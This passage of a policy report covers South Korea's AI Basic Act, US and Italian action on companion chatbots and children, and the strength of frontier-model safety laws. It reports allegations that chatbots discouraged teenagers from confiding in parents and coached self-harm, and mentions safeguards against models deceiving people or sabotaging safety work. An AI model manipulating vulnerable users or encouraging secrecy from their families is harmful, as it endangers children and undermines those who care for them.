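Lawmakers have also proposed stricter rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would make companies define in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another would treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Others would loosen the act, for example by no longer requiring a label when AI has only corrected a picture's colours.

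### Too vague or too weak?

Businesses and their critics agree that the act is unclear but want it clarified in opposite ways, most clearly for AI that a company builds for its own use. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked for 19 changes to the law. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI services for outside customers (박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*).

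Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, worries instead that the act could miss some companies that use AI. It regulates companies that "provide" AI or products that use it. A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, which would make it hard for them to challenge the result. Kang did not say the bank's argument was correct, but said the law should rule it out, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

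The two complaints are compatible because "internal AI" covers very different systems. An office tool that summarises documents affects few people outside the company, and 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's column, explains that using one does not by itself bring a company under the act. By contrast, an internal loan-screening system can determine whether a family buys a home. A rule based on whom the AI affects, rather than where it runs, would meet Kang's concern and much of the lobby's.

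Kang also finds the boundaries of high-impact AI unclear. The act mentions loans and hiring, but it is uncertain whether it covers setting insurance premiums, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring. When an employee makes the final decision using an AI score, someone has to judge how much the score influenced it.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, sees a gap in how the act handles liability. If an AI agent causes harm after a long chain of decisions, the act does little to divide responsibility between the company that built the model and the company that ran it, or to help the victim get compensation. Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also wants the government to estimate the costs and benefits of any new rule before parliament adopts it.

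Civil society groups have been harsher. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), when the ministry published the draft decree, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and the definition of high-impact AI too narrow, while industry representatives said regulation would damage competitiveness. The government's statement in January that no Korean service was high-impact supports the groups' complaint about scope.

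In August 2026 the government added national AI ethics principles, but they are voluntary. Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, told the Korea Times that "there are no sanctions for not following them" (Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

### Is it a tightening?

The act tightened South Korea's rules by the definition used here, because it added binding duties where the country had no law specific to AI. The duties on notices and labels apply to far more companies than the frontier-model laws in the United States do, and they began on the date parliament had set. The grace period is looser than the act as passed, which would have allowed fines from January 2026.

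The AI Basic Act is arguably not a tightening, because so little of it has any force yet. In the government's view, no AI systems fell under the rules for high-impact AI or for the most powerful models when those rules took effect. The fines are very small and suspended, and parliament's later amendments have mainly helped the industry. If the government keeps extending the grace period, the act will work much like a voluntary code for most companies.

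South Korea made these rules while trying to catch up in AI. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's action plan, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. In September 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, rejected calls to slow down. He argued that slowing down is very different for a country chasing the leaders, but he also wanted "brakes" that work (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*).

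The act therefore counts against the strong claim about rivalry, though a law this mild is not a powerful counterexample. It supports the weak claim better. The ministry wrote that it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating" and kept requirements to the necessary minimum, partly to help the domestic AI industry. Bae presented the resulting decree as a foundation for South Korea's place among the top three. South Korea regulated AI despite its desire to compete, but that desire appears to have made the rules lighter.

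Enforcement of the act would come under more pressure if South Korea built a frontier model. In July 2026 President Lee Jae-myung told officials to prepare for losing access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, whose export the US government had temporarily restricted. Bae replied that South Korea could build a model to match Mythos if the state supplied about 10,000 advanced chips, compared with the 753 it was giving each company in its national AI project (서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*). If the project produces such a model, the act's safety duties could apply to it, and Bae's ministry would then have to enforce them against a company it is helping to catch up with the United States.

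## What have governments done about companion chatbots and children?

US states have regulated companion chatbots much faster than they have frontier models. A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on these products, mostly to protect children, and by mid-October at least nine states had sued OpenAI. Congress has passed no such law, although a Senate committee unanimously approved a ban on AI companions for minors. Many of the politicians involved oppose other AI rules.

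### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

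By June 2026, people had filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, according to MLex (2026). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that families settled five of these suits in January 2026. A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, which is hard to prove because suicide usually has several causes.

In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. A third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children.

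### The Federal Trade Commission's study

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders asking seven companies how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies are Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). All three commissioners voted for the orders.

The FTC asked how the companies make money from keeping users engaged, how they develop and approve characters, what they tell parents about the risks, and how they enforce their own age limits. According to Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, it also asked how long each age group spends with companion chatbots, which characters are most popular, and how often conversations turn sexual. PPC Land reports that the companies had 45 days to answer.

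The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Companies must reply, but the FTC cannot use the study itself to fine them or force them to change a product. To do either, it would need to show in a separate case that a company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that if the facts pointed to violations, the agency "should not hesitate to act".

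By June 2026 the FTC's study had not led to a report or a case. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told MLex that such studies usually take about five years, but he expected to publish this one in 2027. The agency had chosen only a few companies so that it could finish the report before the industry changed completely. Ferguson wanted to understand the market before suing anyone: "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." The FTC opened a separate, broader safety investigation in 2026.

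The study is therefore a very mild tightening. When Ferguson announced it, he also stressed keeping the United States a "global leader" in the industry, and he evidently saw no conflict between that goal and the study.

### State attorneys general go to court

State attorneys general have been more aggressive. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about harm to children. Texas began investigating whether Character.AI had deceptively offered mental health services to children. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging among other things that a gunman had sought advice from ChatGPT before a deadly shooting at Florida State University.

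Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it already has safeguards for teenagers and wants rules that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

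The allegations in all nine suits are still unproven. The eight suits filed in October rely on ordinary consumer protection law, which the FTC would also use. That law fits these cases better than it fits the AI break-ins of 2026, because the people harmed were using the company's own product.

The states have reason to think this approach can work. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. But that case concerned social media and had much wider backing. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

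### The first state laws

New York's companion-chatbot law was the first to take effect, in November 2025, followed by California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists ten more states with such laws. Hawaii's is also in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

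All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting when someone expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that person to help. Oregon also requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot responds if the person keeps expressing such thoughts after the first referral.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition may cover a general assistant that was never advertised as a friend, which matters because Raine was using ChatGPT. When a company knew that a user was a minor, SB 243 also required it to suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

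Users who suffer an injury because a company broke SB 243 can sue the company themselves, so enforcement depends less on the attorney general than it does under SB 53.

Connecticut's SB 5 is stricter in design than most states' laws, which require reasonable measures against harmful conversations. It forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. The company cannot defend itself just by showing that it tried to prevent those interactions.

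California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill with a similar approach, in 2025. Newsom feared it could amount to a complete ban on minors using the products, and he vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243.

### California and New York go further

Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it repeals SB 243's rules for minors and replaces them with a much longer list. Before releasing a chatbot that children can use, a company will have to assess whether it could cause them physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. The company will also have to publish a child safety policy, offer parental controls and undergo independent audits.

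New York's second law, which Hochul signed on 28 October, bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for minors. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, use flattery, or encourage secrecy, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The ban also protects any user whose age the company has not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could shut the chatbot down.

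The New York law exempts chatbots that a company offers only for customer service, research or technical help, provided they cannot discuss anything else (Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026)). A general assistant would probably not qualify. Legislators passed the bill unanimously (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)).

| Law | In effect from | Special rules for minors |
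|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 2025 | None |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Break reminders and measures against sexual content, if the company knows the user's age |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 2027 | No companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| New York's second law | January 2027 | Twelve kinds of features banned |
| California SB 1119 | January 2027, with most duties from July | Age checks or protection for everyone, risk assessments, parental controls, audits |

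Suppose a 15-year-old in California tells a companion app that she is 18 and talks to the same character every night. SB 243's special protections for minors do not apply, because the company does not know she is one. SB 1119 closes this gap. Her phone will pass the app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, based on the age entered when someone set up her account. The company then counts as knowing her age range. By default, it must turn off push notifications and the character's memory of earlier conversations.

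If a child uses a companion chatbot through a website, the company will need a way to estimate her age, such as analysing her face. California's proposed regulations would not let the company rely on asking her. The company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections required for children, or it can identify minors and exclude them, which frees it from most of the other duties. Some companies may decide that excluding teenagers is cheaper than making the product safe for them.

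### The GUARD Act and the count of bills

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interactions. It would also require companies to verify users' ages and all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026), companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or others.

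The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, while parents who had lost children watched. The latest action was on 11 May, when the bill joined the Senate's list of measures awaiting a vote, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Other senators prefer less drastic rules. The CHATBOT Act, by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. In June, John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which also emphasises privacy and parents' role, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

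Counts of state chatbot bills depend on how broadly the category is defined. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 bills specifically on chatbots as of August 2026. By June, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 464 bills since 2025, but that total includes bills on AI in areas such as health care.

### Italy's fine against Replika

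In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million. Mills reports that the authority objected because Luka had weak age checks, processed data about users' emotions without a proper legal basis, and poorly explained how it used data, especially children's.

The authority relied on the EU's general data protection law, which is much older than the current chatbots. Like the American consumer protection suits, the fine shows that governments can tighten the rules through enforcement alone. It is weak evidence of how rivalry affects regulation, since Italy was penalising a foreign company and has no leading companion app of its own to protect.

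### What companies changed

Character.AI made the biggest change. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it later introduced selfie-based age checks. Meta restricted its chatbots' discussion of self-harm and other topics with teenagers, and OpenAI announced parental controls, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*. In August 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards.

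Many of these changes came before the first state laws on minors took effect, so lawsuits, bad publicity and the prospect of regulation probably did more to cause them than the laws themselves.

There is little public evidence on whether the changes have made children safer. Critics of the early measures pointed to harmful conversations that continued despite safeguards. OpenAI says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. But that average could include a small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours, whom the laws are mainly meant to protect.

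Restrictions can also cause harm. Some users reported grief when Replika limited its romantic features under regulatory pressure in February 2023. Suddenly removing a lonely teenager's companion could cause similar distress, so how a company makes the change matters.

### Age checks, free speech and weak evidence

A company cannot reliably identify children without checking adults too, which may mean collecting face scans or identity documents from everyone. Ambrose of ITIF, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, wants parents to mark a child's device instead, so that apps receive only a signal that the user is underage. California's age signal for apps works in much the same way but is compulsory. The privacy objection is stronger for websites, where no such signal is available.

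The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that the CHATBOT Act imposes a single approach to parenting on every family (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). Supporters can reply that parents would choose the settings. But a teenager may have good reason to ask a chatbot about something in private, such as abuse at home.

Laws that restrict what a chatbot tells a user are more vulnerable to free speech challenges. Character.AI argued in the Garcia case that the US Constitution protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld compulsory age checks for pornography sites. Courts may be more sceptical of restrictions on chatbots because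 chatbots also help children with homework.

New York's law is particularly open to dispute because some of its categories are broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot tells a 12-year-old she is brilliant for solving a fraction problem, someone has to decide whether this is encouragement or illegal flattery. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by defining the terms more precisely.

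Ferguson and Ambrose both worry that lawmakers are acting on too little evidence. Ferguson thinks the debate relies mainly on anecdotes and prominent cases, and hopes the FTC's report will help. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that people with few offline contacts who sought emotional support from Character.AI became lonelier over time. This is concerning, but people whose lives are getting worse may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

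Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, answers that "lives are being lost, so we have to act". This is a good argument for crisis referrals and for telling users that they are talking to a machine, since these measures place little burden on users even if the benefits turn out to be small. A ban needs better evidence, because it would also take chatbots away from teenagers whom they help. Ambrose opposes bans but accepts that recent suicides show a clear need for effective rules.

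### Why opponents of AI regulation support these rules

Cruz, who led the Senate effort to ban state AI laws, wrote the CHATBOT Act with Schatz, who opposed such bans. The GUARD Act's cosponsors include conservative Republicans such as Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, according to Senator Hawley's office. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Even Trump's order against state AI laws made a limited exception for child safety, and a March 2026 White House framework endorsed parental controls and protections against sexual and self-harm content.

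Part of the explanation is that the victims are identifiable children with grieving parents, whereas the catastrophes that frontier-model laws address have mostly not happened. Lawmakers also regret how little they did about social media. PYMNTS describes them as sensitive to criticism of that record and keen to show that they can act on chatbots. Conservatives who distrust regulators may distrust large technology companies even more when their children are involved.

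The companies have still resisted. Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" before the committee's vote (Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*). McQue found that technology companies were helping states write chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. Commercial self-interest is enough to explain this resistance, without foreign competition.

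The rules also do little to weaken the country's position in its competition with China. A company can turn off a character's memory for a 14-year-old and still train the world's most powerful model. It may lose some young users, along with their subscriptions and data, but a government that cares about military or scientific leadership has little reason to worry about that.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier therefore hardly applies. If rules on children's chatbots barely slow anyone down, a government gains little by being lax and can be strict whatever its rival does.

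The state laws contradict the strong claim as worded, but they are poor evidence against the narrower claim that rivalry makes governments loosen the rules that would slow their most capable developers. If the narrower claim were true, politicians would still protect children from chatbots while refusing to limit the training of frontier models.

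## How strong are the new rules?

The new rules put heavy demands on only a few developers, and only the EU can impose a fine large enough to matter to a leading AI company. The US frontier-model laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, and reviewers have given most of those plans poor grades. Critics say the laws only require what companies already did, which is largely true of the plans, but audits, registration and regular reports to officials were new to at least some companies.

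### The rules side by side

This table compares the main rules, including those that governments repealed or postponed.

| Rule | Coverage | Duties | Outside verification | Sanctions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | None required | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
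| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, plus registration | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same, plus registration | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | All providers, with the strictest duties generally above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, and removal from the market | Information requests since August 2026 |
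| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Most AI providers, but very few for the safety duties | Notices, labels, risk management | None required | About $20,300 | Fines suspended until at least January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots that children can use | Risk assessments, parental controls, a safety policy | Independent audits | Includes lawsuits by harmed children or their parents | From January 2027, mostly from July |
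| US reporting duty (repealed) | Companies training or planning models above 10^26 operations | Report training, security and test results | None | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Ended January 2025 |
| US testing scheme (voluntary) | Companies that agree to take part | None | Government tests | None | None |
| EU high-risk duties (postponed) | Providers of AI for sensitive uses or safety parts | Manage risks, check data, allow human oversight | Often only an internal assessment | None until the duties begin | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

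The EU's rules cover the most models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that three models, from xAI and OpenAI, were trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen more with between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's strictest duties would apply to all of these models, but SB 53 would apply only to the first three.

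Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher. CSIS does not include Anthropic among the developers it expects SB 53 to cover. But Anthropic has published a compliance document that, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), follows the law's wording on updates almost exactly, so the company evidently expects to be covered.

The EU's code is also the only one of these rules that commits a company to hold back a model that fails the company's own safety criteria. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons.

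The postponed EU rules cover far more companies than the frontier-model laws do, and their delay matters more to someone applying for a job in 2027 than anything in SB 53. The frontier-model rules have tightened, and they matter more to someone worried about AI-assisted biological weapons. Counting how many rules tightened or loosened would hide this difference.

### What the fines would cost

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $5.7 million an hour. The table shows the most it could owe under each rule, and how long it would take to earn that much.

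| | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About $20,300 | 0.00004% | 13 seconds |
| New York, for a year without registration | $365,000 | 0.0007% | 4 minutes |
| California, New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

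The developer would have to commit 1,500 separate violations in California to owe as much as the EU could fine it. This comparison uses maximum penalties, however, and the European Commission had not fined any model developer under the Act by early December 2026.

A fine's effect also depends on the chance of having to pay it. If the developer could save $10 million by skipping a safety measure, it would still come out ahead with a 50 percent chance of a $1 million fine in California, which would cost it $500,000 on average. A 1 percent chance of the EU's maximum fine would cost it $15 million on average, more than it saved. So the EU can deter this developer even if it rarely imposes large fines, but California can't deter it with fines alone.

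A small fine is even less effective when obeying the law is expensive. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this point about laws that require developers to disclose their training data. Disclosure may expose a developer to copyright or privacy claims, so the developer may rationally prefer to break the law. California would probably enforce its own training-data requirement through a law that sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A company could reason the same way about reporting a safety incident if it feared that the report would lead to lawsuits.

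### Market access, liability and reputation

Losing access to a market can cost much more than a fine. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers. If the imagined developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $34 million for each day its products were off the market. After 44 days, its losses would equal the maximum fine.

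The frontier-model laws in California and Illinois give officials no such power. New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model there without registering, but registration is easy. The most drastic federal action against a model in 2026 relied on export controls, not a safety law. In June, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS.

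Lawsuits can also cost more than fines. Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media was twelve times the imagined developer's maximum EU fine. A published safety framework could help a plaintiff because it records which precautions the company itself considered necessary. But most of the new laws do not let victims sue for violations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that, of the bills it covered from that year's session, only SB 1119, the chatbot law, allows such suits.

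A company that breaks a safety law may also lose customers and investors. Brookings, another Washington think tank, suggests that buyers and investors may come to expect transparency reports and risk assessments, even from start-ups that the law does not cover. But a violation only harms a company's reputation if outsiders learn of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

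### How do the companies' safety documents score?

Companies' reports to the states are confidential, so researchers have instead graded what companies publish. Most of these studies measure quality or openness, not whether companies obey the law.

Companies' safety rules have received low grades. According to CSIS, SaferAI rated every company's risk management weak or very weak, and the best company scored 34 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. It warned that unless companies list their changes, outsiders cannot tell whether a revision adapts a framework or weakens it.

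For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

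The institute campaigns for AI safety, and its reviewers graded against their own standards, which are stricter than the law. A framework with a poor grade can still be legal, since SB 53 specifies which topics a company must cover but not what it must promise. Mistral, which signed the EU's code, got an F because it has not published a framework. It may still have followed the code, because signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office and the public may never see them.

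Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked whether readers can tell when a company changes its promises. He compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, he checked whether the company disclosed it in its own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

Companies published such accounts for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They did not clearly identify 64 percent of these changes. They omitted 30 percent of all the changes entirely and mentioned others only in general terms, such as by saying that their procedural commitments had changed.

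Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as AI "substantially accelerating" research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It later deleted the reference to doubling, which makes it harder to tell when a model has reached that level, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

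SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but this seems to have made little difference so far. Companies did not clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Another weakness of the study, which Zhu acknowledges, is that language models helped with the coding and did all the reliability checks, so no other person independently confirmed his judgements. The figures moved by a few points when he tried different models, but the main findings held.

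Signing the EU's code has had little visible effect on openness either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which measures how much developers disclose, scored signatories 11.2 points higher than other developers. But it suggests that the code hardly influenced the scores, because the code came out partway through work on the index and the EU could not yet impose fines. More open companies may have been more willing to sign.

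*MÖVE* (2026), a later benchmark for the German public sector, found almost no gap in transparency between signatories and other developers. It covered 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories averaged 27.6 for transparency, against 26.3 for the rest. They disclosed more about how to use their models but less about training data and energy. This is probably because more of the other developers let anyone download their models, which requires them to publish technical details.

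### Do the laws only write down what companies already did?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed and that those that passed "mirror industrial practice". Brookings similarly says much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. If so, the laws formally tighten the rules but change little in practice.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, provides some of the best evidence for this objection. It compared a draft of the code's safety section with documents from more than a dozen companies and found that, for most of the measures, at least five companies had already described something relevant. The study did not test whether the companies did what they described, and a measure that five companies had adopted could still be new to the others.

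Companies can fall far short of the safety practices they describe. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 22.9 percent for protecting model weights and 34.4 percent for letting outsiders report problems. The score for protecting model weights may be too low, because companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Still, a law that makes companies keep such promises would require them to do more than they do now.

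It is also unclear how voluntary the existing practices were. At least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels were then drafting rules that would require frameworks. But many companies had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so the coming laws may not have been the main reason they produced them. Legal pressure more plausibly explains later improvements to the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached.

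Several duties were new to at least one company:

| Duty | Where it applies | Evidence that it was new |
|---|---|---|
| Explain material changes to the framework | California, EU code | xAI gave no account of four revisions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Have an independent auditor check compliance with the framework | Illinois, from 2028 | In July 2026 reviewers were still urging Google DeepMind and Meta to set up audits |
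| Publish a summary of training data | EU | The Commission questioned more than 30 companies, many of which had published little or nothing |
| Register and name major owners | New York | The state had no such register before |

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outsiders had little oversight of the models companies use to automate their own research. California, New York and the EU's code now also require developers to report privately to officials on their internal use of models. Developers may have assessed the risks of this use before, but they did not have to send the results to a government office.

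Companies might not comply with the new rules. xAI's June 2026 revision contained 44 material changes, and Zhu found no explanation of them. SB 53 probably covers xAI, because xAI has trained models using more than 10^26 operations and its owner, SpaceX, has far more than $500 million in revenue. The missing explanation may therefore be a violation, unless xAI published one that Zhu missed or can argue that the changes were not material under the law.

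### Can the laws stop companies from backing out?

A law that only codifies existing practice is still useful if it stops companies from abandoning the practice later. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

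SB 53 allows this kind of retreat, because a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes a justification. The law does make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly.

There is no clear public case of a law forcing a company to keep a safety practice it wanted to drop. The closest is Anthropic's commitment to security audits. When Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in 2026, it moved this commitment into the separate document it uses for legal compliance. If that document counts as its framework under SB 53, Anthropic must keep the commitment or publicly justify changing it. But nobody outside the company knows whether it would have dropped the audits without the law, and Zhu notes that Anthropic's account of the revision never mentioned the move.

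The first public allegation of a violation shows how hard it can be to hold a company to its framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

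OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of whether a model could work this way (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

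The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. California's law does not require an audit, which could have settled the question before the release. Even so, the dispute would have had no legal consequences a year earlier, because breaking the framework was not illegal then. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company can choose its own plan and change it when it likes.

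### Is disclosure a basis for stricter rules?

Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law was never meant to be enough. Newsom said it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. In the Carnegie report on implementing the law, Ziosi and her co-authors call it a "critical first step" that produces evidence for later policy.

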